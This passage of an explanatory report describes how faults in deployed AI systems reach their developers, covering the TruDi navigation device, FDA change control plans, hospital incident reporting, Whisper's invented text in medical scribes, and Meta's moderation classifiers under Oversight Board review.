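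Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong. Integra also said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries.

Integra is right about the limits of these reports. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or whether it has become more frequent. FDA received roughly three reports a year about TruDi before the change and 25 a year afterwards, about nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation stayed the same. The public record does not show how many operations used it. Publicity and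 lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and FDA sometimes receives several about one event.

The rise could also be real but have a cause other than machine learning. According to Acclarent, the new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. The alleged problem in most of the injury reports is different: the system showed an instrument in the wrong place. That could happen if the system aligned the scan badly with the patient's head, its sensors lost track of the instrument, or the update disturbed older code. The new feature could also have been at fault, with the person filing the report describing the problem loosely.

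A better test would be to run the recorded data from each operation through the old and new versions of the software. If only the new version showed the instrument in the wrong place, the update would be the likely cause, and engineers could then switch off the machine learning to see whether the error remained. This test is possible only if someone kept the recordings. The manufacturer is the obvious party to run it, but it is also defending itself in court.

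FDA scientists test how AI devices perform in different clinical situations, but there are fewer of them than before. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in the main unit for this work left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department replied that FDA holds AI devices to the same standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### Retraining without a new clearance

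A manufacturer that finds a fault in a model may need FDA's permission to correct it. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, for which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new clearance, so a company that wants to retrain a model every few months would have to apply repeatedly. FDA already authorised 86 AI devices between April and June 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

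A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for future changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The company submits the plan with its application for the device. Under FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

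For the program that misses fractures in patients over 80, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on new X-rays of the same bones. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 90% of the fractures in a fixed test set and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. If the new version passed, the manufacturer could release it. The manufacturer could not use the same plan to add tumour detection, and it would need a new application to lower the 90% minimum.

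This makes it easier for the company to choose a training change over a warning in the manual. The fixed test also works as a regression test if the company adds past failures to it. However, the company has to foresee the kind of change it will need, and an incident may expose a problem nobody planned for. Even with the plan, the company still has to learn from the hospitals that patients over 80 are getting worse results.

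### Hospital reports without names

Hospitals have reporting channels besides FDA's. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals send confidential, "blinded" reports of AI safety events to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns across hospitals without revealing who reported them. These events include near misses, biased outputs and a drop in performance after an update. Hospitals can use an existing Patient Safety Organization, a body that collects such reports under federal legal protection.

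That protection eases the fear of lawsuits. The guidance also favors voluntary reports, on the grounds that compulsory ones could burden hospitals and hold back innovation. But when reports are voluntary, a hospital with little time or interest can report nothing.

ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, has run a free, confidential reporting network for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI expanded it to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network accepts reports on regulated devices and on AI scribes, which draft notes of consultations and mostly fall outside device regulation. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they believe a specific device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*.

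ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey is too small to show how common errors are, but the people who were unsure whether they had seen one were unlikely to have reported it.

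ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that the network had begun to receive AI reports by November. He also announced an FDA contract to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. Such measurements could reveal drift and subgroup errors that individual reports miss. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable.

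To reproduce a fault, a developer needs the input, the output, the software version and the hospital's settings, but rarely the patient's name. De-identifying a report can remove some of this information along with the name. Under Safe Harbor, a common de-identification method in US privacy law, a hospital removes device serial numbers, most places smaller than a state, and every date more precise than the year. A developer that knows only the year may be unable to tell which of several versions was running, or to find the matching log before someone deletes it. Waymo traced its school bus fault to one software release partly because it knew when the violations had begun.

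Withholding the hospital's identity can do as much damage. If each hospital trains its own copy of a model, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the developer cannot trace a fault without knowing which hospital reported it.

Hospitals can avoid much of this loss. The software version and alert threshold don't identify a patient, so a blinded report can include them. Privacy law also allows an expert to approve a data set that keeps more detail if the risk of identifying someone is very small. An organisation such as ECRI, which knows who sent a report, could pass the developer's questions to the hospital without telling the developer which hospital it is.

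The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also recommend a separate feedback channel between hospitals and their vendors. Under a contract that protects patient data, a hospital can send the developer the scan with its date and settings. The developer could then rerun the case and add it to its tests, while other hospitals would learn about the problem from the blinded report. The guidance lets each hospital decide when to tell the vendor, so a hospital could file the blinded report and never send the scan.

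## AI medical scribes built on another company's model

An AI medical scribe records a patient's visit, a speech model turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model drafts a note for the clinician to check. The recording may be gone before anyone notices a mistake, whereas a hospital that finds an error in an AI reading of a scan still has the scan and can send it to the developer. The models often come from companies other than the scribe's maker. According to the law firm Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, scribes commonly use the same language models as ChatGPT and Claude. The clinic, the product maker and the model developer can therefore be three separate organisations, or four if different companies developed the two models.

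### Invented sentences in Whisper

OpenAI released the speech model Whisper in September 2022, and anyone can download a copy. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on 13,140 clips from a research archive of interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023, then checked by hand the clips where the two transcripts differed and Whisper had written more words than the speaker said.

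Whisper invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same both times. Typically, Whisper transcribed the speech accurately and then added sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful, for example because they described violence or gave someone a made-up illness. In one, Whisper added that a speaker who had mentioned a viral infection took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", which do not exist.

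Among speakers without aphasia, 1.2% of clips contained an invented passage. The clips averaged about ten seconds, so a ten-minute visit is as long as about 60 clips. At that rate, about half of such visits would contain at least one invented passage. This is only a rough estimate for Whisper as it was in early 2023, and medical products add their own training and checks.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia. These speakers pause more, and on average 41% of the length of their clips contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper fills such gaps with plausible text, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. Their statistical model supports a modest link, with the odds of invented text rising by about 28% when the silent share rises from 15% to 41%.

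When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain the drop, because about two-thirds of the clips had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers attributed the drop to an update OpenAI made in late November. Their paper came out the following year, so it did not prompt the update, though OpenAI may have heard about the problem from others.

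Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech model, would not have revealed the fault. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so a harmless stutter can count as much as an invented drug. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023. Whisper had the third-best word error rate after they adjusted for differences between speakers and recordings, but it was the only service in which they found invented text.

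### Nabla's scribe

*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, brought the problem to public attention. Schellmann was also one of Koenecke's co-authors. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but the company Nabla had built a medical scribe on it. More than 30,000 clinicians had started using the scribe, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

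Nabla's software erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". OpenAI told the reporters that it appreciated the research, kept studying how to reduce invented text and used feedback in its model updates. It did not commit to a particular change. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working on it.

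Raison and Humeau soon gave a fuller answer in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, explaining that Nabla had spent three years and $5 million training its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Like the hospitals that train Epic's second sepsis model, Nabla had taken over part of the developer's role, so it could change how its version was trained without asking OpenAI.

Nabla also checks the draft note by splitting it into single facts and using a language model to check whether the transcript and patient information support each one. This should catch facts that the note-writing model invents, but it is much less likely to catch a sentence that the speech model invents, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

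Four days after the Associated Press story, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run the 187 clips through its own speech model and found no invented text. Reviewers had checked the results three times. But the test was fairly easy, since OpenAI's updated service had already transcribed 175 of the clips without inventing text. The researchers had also selected the clips because an older version of Whisper failed on them, and a model trained differently may fail on others. Nabla promised to publish the code for its test but had not added it to the post as of 2026.

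Another team tested its own modified model, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), on the study's recordings. The team found no harmful invented text, but the model repeated itself in a loop on 10 recordings. Because the archive had kept the audio, other developers could in effect use the study's recordings as a small regression test.

### Newer models and old copies

OpenAI has since tested for the same fault internally. It played its December 2025 transcription model clips of background noise and of speech with gaps, including silence. The model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations (invented output) than the second version of Whisper, and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's previous GPT-4o transcription models. By these figures, the previous models already produced only about a third as many hallucinations as that version of Whisper.

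Outside researchers have kept testing Whisper, often on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.88% on a different set of recordings. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27.33% but made transcription of real speech slightly worse. Neither rate applies to a medical visit, where people are talking most of the time, but the fault persisted after the 2023 update.

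An old model can stay in use after its developer releases a better one. OpenAI cannot update copies of Whisper that other people have downloaded, and Burke and Schellmann reported 4.2 million downloads of one version in a single month. Companies that use OpenAI's servers have to change the model's name in their own code to switch, according to OpenAI's *Migrating from Whisper to gpt-transcribe*. Developers have also trained newer speech models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass the fault on, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

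A product maker deciding whether to switch models may not find the figure it needs. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* ranks OpenAI's latest model against competitors by word error rate, and Whisper had looked respectable by that measure.

### Wrong drugs and diagnoses in England

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began studying scribes after patients complained of errors in their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), published in July, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories that people volunteered. One patient, who was also a health professional, found a misdiagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. If they believed that, they had no reason to report the error to the company that made the scribe.

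More cases emerged on 31 August, when the Guardian reported a warning from the watchdog. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises them. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another wrongly recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third dropped the first word of "null demyelination", so the patient's record showed nerve damage that the test had not found. The NHS in England was using 27 different scribes.

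These stories show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. Scribes also have benefits. For example, a study of nine NHS services in London found that they shortened appointments.

Doctors in Australia have reported similar errors. The medical insurer Avant published examples from doctors, including a record of a neurological examination that never took place, according to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*. Insurers could be a useful channel for such findings because doctors already have a reason to talk to them.

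### The regulator's position

Stanciuc wrote that the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, had not classified scribes as medical devices. This is true of basic scribes but too broad if applied to all scribes. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), issued a month before the Guardian story, classifies a product by what its manufacturer intends it to do. A scribe that only transcribes, summarises or drafts text for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself, or if the manufacturer advertises it as guiding treatment.

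The classification affects whether errors reach the regulator. Manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains. Those duties don't cover a basic scribe, even if it records the wrong drug and the mistake injures someone. York (2026), a health technology consultant, says the guidance reverses the much broader position NHS England took in April 2025.

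The MHRA reasons that a clinician reviews the draft and remains in charge, but in the Healthwatch cases, errors got past that review. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that the guidance leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and hospital trusts, and that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on healthcare AI. Healthwatch England had intended its research to inform that commission.

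### What happens to a clinician's correction

If a doctor notices the sentence about Prozac in a draft and deletes it, the patient's record will be correct. Doctors have a strong reason to do this because they are liable for errors in their notes whether or not they used AI, as Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*. They have much less reason to spend another five minutes explaining the error to the product maker.

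The product maker may learn of the deletion anyway. Raison and Humeau write that Nabla uses clinicians' edits and comments to detect errors and improve its models. An edit doesn't always mean there was an error, since the doctor may have deleted a sentence that was accurate but unimportant. To find out what went wrong, an engineer has to compare the records from each stage.

| Records compared | What the comparison can reveal |
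|---|---|
| Draft and final note | What the clinician changed, but not always why |
| Transcript and draft | Whether the language model added, dropped or changed something |
| Audio and transcript | Whether the speech model misheard or invented something |

If the transcript doesn't mention Prozac, the language model probably added it. If it does, someone has to listen to the audio to find out whether the speech model invented the sentence or misheard another drug's name, or whether the doctor said it and forgot.

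The product maker also needs permission to use the edit, because the note contains patient data. In the United States, a company that handles patient data for a clinic may use it only as privacy law and its contract with the clinic allow. In Britain, a company processing data on a clinic's behalf must follow the clinic's instructions. A contract could therefore let the company use a clinic's data to investigate an error there but not to train a model for all its clinics. Raison and Humeau do not say on what terms Nabla uses edits.

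The correction is unlikely to reach OpenAI automatically. If the product maker runs a downloaded copy of Whisper on its own computers, OpenAI receives neither the audio nor the transcript. If it uses OpenAI's servers, OpenAI processes the audio, but the doctor deletes the sentence later, in the product maker's software.

Someone at the product maker would have to decide to send OpenAI the example. Raison and Humeau describe using corrections to improve Nabla's models but do not mention sharing them with OpenAI. Nabla has a commercial reason not to share them, because it advertises its accuracy and a better Whisper would help its competitors too.

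### Deleting or keeping the recordings

Patients have good reasons to want recordings deleted. In the Healthwatch poll, 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. Someone who expects a company to keep the recording may leave out something the doctor needs to know. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let her child's health provider share audio with outside companies. Nabla explained its policy by saying that clinicians' feedback had convinced it that storing every visit would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved.

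Doctors can check a scribe's draft while they remember the visit, but a patient may not read the note until weeks later. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. A recording could show whether the scribe had misheard them. Without one, the clinic has only a fluent note and the memories of the doctor and patient, and the developer has no audio to test the scribe on.

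As a compromise, Nabla lets clinicians store the audio of individual visits if their employer allows it and the patient consents. This gives engineers some real examples, but probably few from the sensitive visits that patients least want recorded. Clinicians also have to choose to store the audio before they know whether the note will be wrong.

Testers can avoid the privacy problem by acting out visits. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests with two simulated consultations and found that scribes recommended by the province produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The testers could keep everything and knew what each speaker had said. Simulated visits suit regression tests, but they can only include problems that somebody thought to act out.

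A product maker could also keep all recordings for a short, fixed period and delete them unless someone reports an error. Deleting them when the doctor signs the note would be too early, because some of the errors in the Healthwatch cases were discovered only when patients read their records. A few weeks would give patients time to check, provided they knew that an AI scribe had been used.

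## Meta's moderation systems and the Oversight Board

When Meta removes a post from Facebook or Instagram, the user can appeal directly to the company, which owns both platforms and trains the models that moderate them. By contrast, the company that trained an AI scribe's speech model may never learn that a doctor deleted an invented sentence from a draft. Meta, called Facebook until 2021, also set up the Oversight Board as an outside check on its moderation decisions. The board began work in 2020 and hears cases from users whose appeals to Meta have failed. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. It can also recommend wider changes, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but may reject.

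A wrongful removal rarely injures anyone, but it can take away health information or political criticism that the platform's own rules allow.

### Scores, thresholds and matching banks

A moderation classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on nudity. If the score passes a threshold set by the company, software removes the post without human review. A post that scores below the threshold but still fairly high may go to a human reviewer.

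Suppose 1,200 posts break the nudity rule in one day. With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier removes 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rule. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 90%. If the company raises the threshold to 0.95, the classifier removes 500 posts, of which 490 break the rule. Precision rises to 98% and wrongful removals fall from 100 to 10, but 710 posts that break the rule now stay up instead of 300. Raising the threshold doesn't improve the classifier itself, which still removes a medical photograph that it scores at 0.97.

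A matching bank is a simpler system that finds copies of images reviewers have already judged. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta converts each judged image into a string of data, called a hash, and stores it in the bank. Software then checks new uploads and existing posts for matches. Depending on the bank, it deletes the match, covers it with a warning or leaves it alone because reviewers found the image harmless. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) noted in comments to the Board that such a bank finds only duplicates of known images, not new violations. The bank therefore applies the reviewers' decision, including any mistake, to every copy it finds.

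### What an appeal can teach a classifier

After a successful appeal, Meta has the post, the classifier's decision and a reviewer's verdict that the decision was wrong, which together make a ready-made training example. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a reply to one of the Board's rulings, explains that the company's models learn from large sets of posts that reviewers have confirmed as either breaking or following the rules. It does not specify how many of these come from appeals.

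Labels from appeals against removals cover only the removals that users noticed and appealed. They leave out the forbidden posts that the classifier missed, so a model trained too heavily on them could become too lenient. Reviewers also make mistakes. Meta wrote that reviewers handled most appeals but that automation could also help to re-review decisions. If software decides an appeal, the resulting label contains no human correction.

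A developer can avoid the bias towards people who appeal by rechecking a random sample of removals, as the Board recommended to Meta in 2021. A single successful appeal is still useful as a regression test.

### A breast cancer post in Brazil

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It had eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The rules allowed nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer, and the user appealed, but Meta restored the post only in December, after the campaign had ended and the Board had chosen the case.

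The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that Meta learned of the error only through the Board. The user's appeal had not alerted Meta to it, and the Board could not tell whether a person had ever looked at the appeal. Meta asked the Board to drop the case because the post was back up, and argued that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had made the decision. The Board refused, partly because companies could otherwise avoid explaining what had gone wrong by restoring the post.

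The Board and Meta then disagreed about the cause. In its January 2021 ruling, the Board blamed the software's failure to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese, and recommended better detection of text in images. Meta replied that its models did take account of such text, but that it could not simply train them to allow every post that mentioned breast cancer, because people added those words to pornography and other forbidden posts to get past the filter. In Meta's view, the classifier's training data contained too few breast cancer posts, since they were very rare on Instagram compared with forbidden nudity.

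Meta knows its classifier far better than the Board does, and its explanation is plausible, but the changes it made are consistent with both its own diagnosis and the Board's. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes an improvement, released in July 2021, that uses text to identify posts about breast cancer. The company also launched a new classifier that recognises health content in images. Unlike the public filings on Cruise's and Waymo's recalls, Meta's account describes a change to the models themselves.

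Over 30 days in February and March 2023, the text improvement sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The health classifier added another 1,000 over a 30-day period. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the Board's efforts to check Meta's work, points out that these numbers have no denominator. The Board had asked how many breast cancer posts Meta removed in total, even if only in Brazil or in Portuguese, but got no answer. The change was a great success if Meta still removed 500 such posts in that period, but it made little difference if Meta removed 100,000. The figures also don't show how many of the 3,500 posts the reviewers allowed.

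The Board had also asked Meta to report how far false detections of nudity had fallen or, failing that, the nudity classifier's precision. Meta instead reported the number of rerouted posts. It could not give a total for the posts saved since July 2021 because its privacy rules had required it to delete the older data.

The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) overturned a similar mistaken removal, of a post about breast self-examination, and repeated that Meta needed to carry out the Board's earlier recommendations in full. One case cannot show whether such removals had become rarer. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, still lists the work on text detection as in progress, but that entry also covers a request for better reporting on automation, which may be the unfinished part.

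### The cartoon in the matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software wrongly removed it because it matched an image in a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta wrongly upheld the removal, this time under its rule against inciting violence.

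Many other people had posted the same cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%), but the image stayed in the bank.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reviewers judge the image | They wrongly put it in the bank, although Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree |
| Software removes copies | It worked as designed |
| Users appeal | They won 210 of 215 appeals |
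| Software counts the successful appeals | It sent an alert to an engineering team |
| Someone rechecks the bank entry | Nobody had done so a month later, when the Board raised the case |
| Meta deletes the entry and restores the posts | It did so only after the Board had selected the case |

The feedback failed between the alert and the people who could review the image again. Meta already had 210 correct verdicts on the image, and its software had detected the pattern. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed the alert on, and Meta did not say when it would otherwise have acted. Retraining would not have helped, because the fault was a single wrong entry in a list.

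The user whose case reached the Board was presumably one of the five who lost their appeals at Meta. The other 210 got their posts back and had no reason to appeal to the Board. If reviewers had decided every appeal correctly, the Board might never have heard about the cartoon, and the software would have kept removing it until somebody at Meta dealt with the alert.

Meta promised several changes in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. The most relevant is an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total, so that reviewers can recheck it. With this feature, the cartoon would probably have been suspended long before the 210th successful appeal. Some teams already had it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. No single team ran all the banks, so the company could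 not apply one fix everywhere. For some established banks, staff picked out entries with many appeals within 48 hours.

Meta's June 2026 table lists the rechecking of banked images as complete "in part". The recommendation to set time limits for removing wrong entries is still in progress. The Board had also asked Meta to publish its banks' error rates for each policy. Meta refused, arguing that a bank is one stage in a longer process and that a later stage may correct its errors. In this case, the later stage did correct 210 posts, but it did not change the bank entry that kept causing the error. Meta also barred the Board from revealing how many posts the bank had removed, because it said the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its systems. The Board could say only that the number was significant even for a company of Meta's size.

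A similar gap later turned up in Meta's register of symbols linked to dangerous organisations. The Board asked Meta to build an alert for sudden waves of wrongful removals caused by those symbols, like the one Meta had created after the cartoon case. In August 2025 Meta replied that it was assessing whether such an alert was feasible.

### Two ways to count

At first, the Board only noted whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. In July 2021 it set up a committee to check what Meta did afterward, and it began stating in each recommendation what would count as proof that Meta had carried it out. The committee looks for evidence that Meta made the change, such as an internal document or a screenshot, and for evidence of the change's effect, such as error rates before and after. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven possible results. Shiffman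 and colleagues give the totals for the 242 recommendations the Board had made by December 2023.

| Result | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 17% |
| Partly carried out, with published proof | 10% |
| Progress reported | 33% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without proof | 19% |
| Declined after a study of feasibility | 5% |
| Declined, ignored or turned into something else | 15% |
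| No reply yet | 1% |

Later totals are less detailed. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had committed to carry out or explore 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Meta's figure can therefore include recommendations it has not yet decided whether to act on. The Board's figure is stricter but also includes unfinished work, so neither percentage measures how many changes Meta completed.

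Meta and the Board can also classify the same recommendation differently. In the breast cancer case, the Board asked Meta to let people appeal automated nudity decisions to a human. The Board wrote in 2024 that Meta had declined, but Meta's 2026 table lists the recommendation as fully implemented and complete. Meta may have changed its practice in between, or it may consider the chance to appeal enough, even if a person does not read every appeal.

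Recommendations about enforcement, which include any change to a classifier, are the hardest to verify because anyone can read a rewritten rule on Meta's website, but proving a change to the moderation software requires internal data. In Shiffman and colleagues' count, enforcement made up 29% of the recommendations with proof of at least partial implementation and 47% of those in progress. An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 30 entries on enforcement, seven of which Meta had completed.

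Meta and the Board also describe their relationship differently. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the Board admitted to frustrations when it reviewed its first five years.

### Training data and thresholds

To judge a classifier from outside, the Board would need a set of test posts, the correct answer and the classifier's score for each, and the threshold for removal. It could then work out how many errors the classifier makes and how that would change at a different threshold. For the Brazilian post, this might show whether the score was barely high enough for removal, in which case a slightly higher threshold could have kept the post up, or so high that only retraining would help.

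The Board has asked Meta for such test sets. Shiffman and colleagues describe the request but do not report that Meta supplied any. They list training data as something a platform probably holds, not as something the Board has received. Meta did tell the Board in confidence what kinds of improvements it had made to the nudity classifier. This helps the Board confirm that something changed, but outside researchers and other developers cannot learn from it.

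Sometimes Meta doesn't have the data either. In 2021, its software flagged a work of Indigenous art as hate speech, and a moderator agreed. The Board then asked Meta to test how accurately it handled art and posts that condemn human rights abuses. Meta replied that it had no convenient sample of posts that its hate speech exceptions allowed, and that experts would have to label each one by hand. Thirteen months later, it gave the Board its precision for hate speech as a whole, which it called "consistently very high". An overall figure can be high even if the software gets most Indigenous art wrong, because such posts are a tiny share of the total.

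Successful appeals could supply part of the missing sample. Meta's table lists a 2021 recommendation as complete in part. The recommendation was to let users state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception to the hate speech rules. A post that a reviewer restores for that reason already has the label that Meta's experts would otherwise have to add. These posts would not be a random sample, but they would be enough to start a test set.

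Two other recommendations were directly about training data. In 2021 the Board found that Meta had misplaced internal guidance from 2017 on posts about dangerous individuals and organisations, and that moderators had made errors without it. According to Meta's *Support of Abdullah Ocalan, founder of the PKK*, the company restored the guidance and trained its moderators to use it. But a classifier trained on the earlier decisions could keep repeating the errors. The Board therefore asked Meta to check its automated systems and, where necessary, remove those errors from the training data. Meta's table lists this recommendation as "no further action".

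Meta gave a different answer in April 2026, when it agreed in full to the Board's request that it audit the data used to train its systems on hateful conduct and keep adding examples of emojis used as insults, in all languages. The work was in progress in June. This is stronger evidence than the cartoon case that the Board can influence training, but so far Meta has only made a commitment and has not shown what it changed.

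### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Board chooses a handful of cases from a very large number of appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, gives rights to every user in the EU whose post a platform removes. The DSA is separate from the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules on reporting serious incidents.

| Duty under the DSA | What it provides | How it could help a developer |
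|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The user learns which rule the post allegedly broke and whether software was involved | Links a mistake to a rule and a type of system |
| Internal complaints | Users can complain free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide | Supplies labels that people have checked |
| Outside dispute bodies | An independent body gives a non-binding decision | Tests the platform's own judgement |
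| Transparency reports | Platforms publish the number of complaints and reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems | Shows trends, if the method stays the same |

Much of this matches what the Board had asked of Meta in the breast cancer case, which was to tell users when software made the decision, let them appeal to a human and publish how often human reviewers reversed automated removals. The law also helped advance some of the Board's other requests. In 2021 the Board had asked Meta to break down its account restrictions by region and country. Meta marked this complete in late 2025 and pointed to its DSA reports, which cover only EU countries.

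People with a good case are more likely to appeal a removal, so if users win 30% of their appeals, it does not follow that 30% of removals were wrong. A low number of reversals can mean that the classifier is accurate or that users have given up on appealing. Rechecking a random sample of removals gives a more reliable error rate, provided the reviewers apply the rules correctly.

Outside bodies can catch mistakes in that rechecking, but they depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, explains that platforms must engage with the centre in good faith but need not follow its rulings. The centre is still pressing platforms to tell it and the user whether they have followed them. When it released the report, the centre complained that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were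 unable or unwilling to send the content it needed for an independent review. The centre can therefore overturn a decision without knowing whether the platform restored the post, let alone whether it used the ruling to correct a classifier.

A complaint under the DSA ends with a decision about one post or account, and a platform that loses does not have to retrain its model. But the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, including to freedom of expression, and reduce them, for example by changing their moderation. A regulator could use this duty to ask why a platform keeps making the same mistake.

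### The 2025 cut in automated enforcement

In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would stop searching for what it called "less severe policy violations" and focus on content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the existing systems had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the company gave no examples of overreach and no error rates to support this claim.

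Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. In December, it published its first worldwide precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025): more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta presumably calculates this by rechecking a sample of removals, much as the Board had recommended almost five years earlier. It also reported that it had mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced on the two platforms. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces each quarter, and at that rate up to 100 million of every 100 billion could be wrongly removed.

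By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

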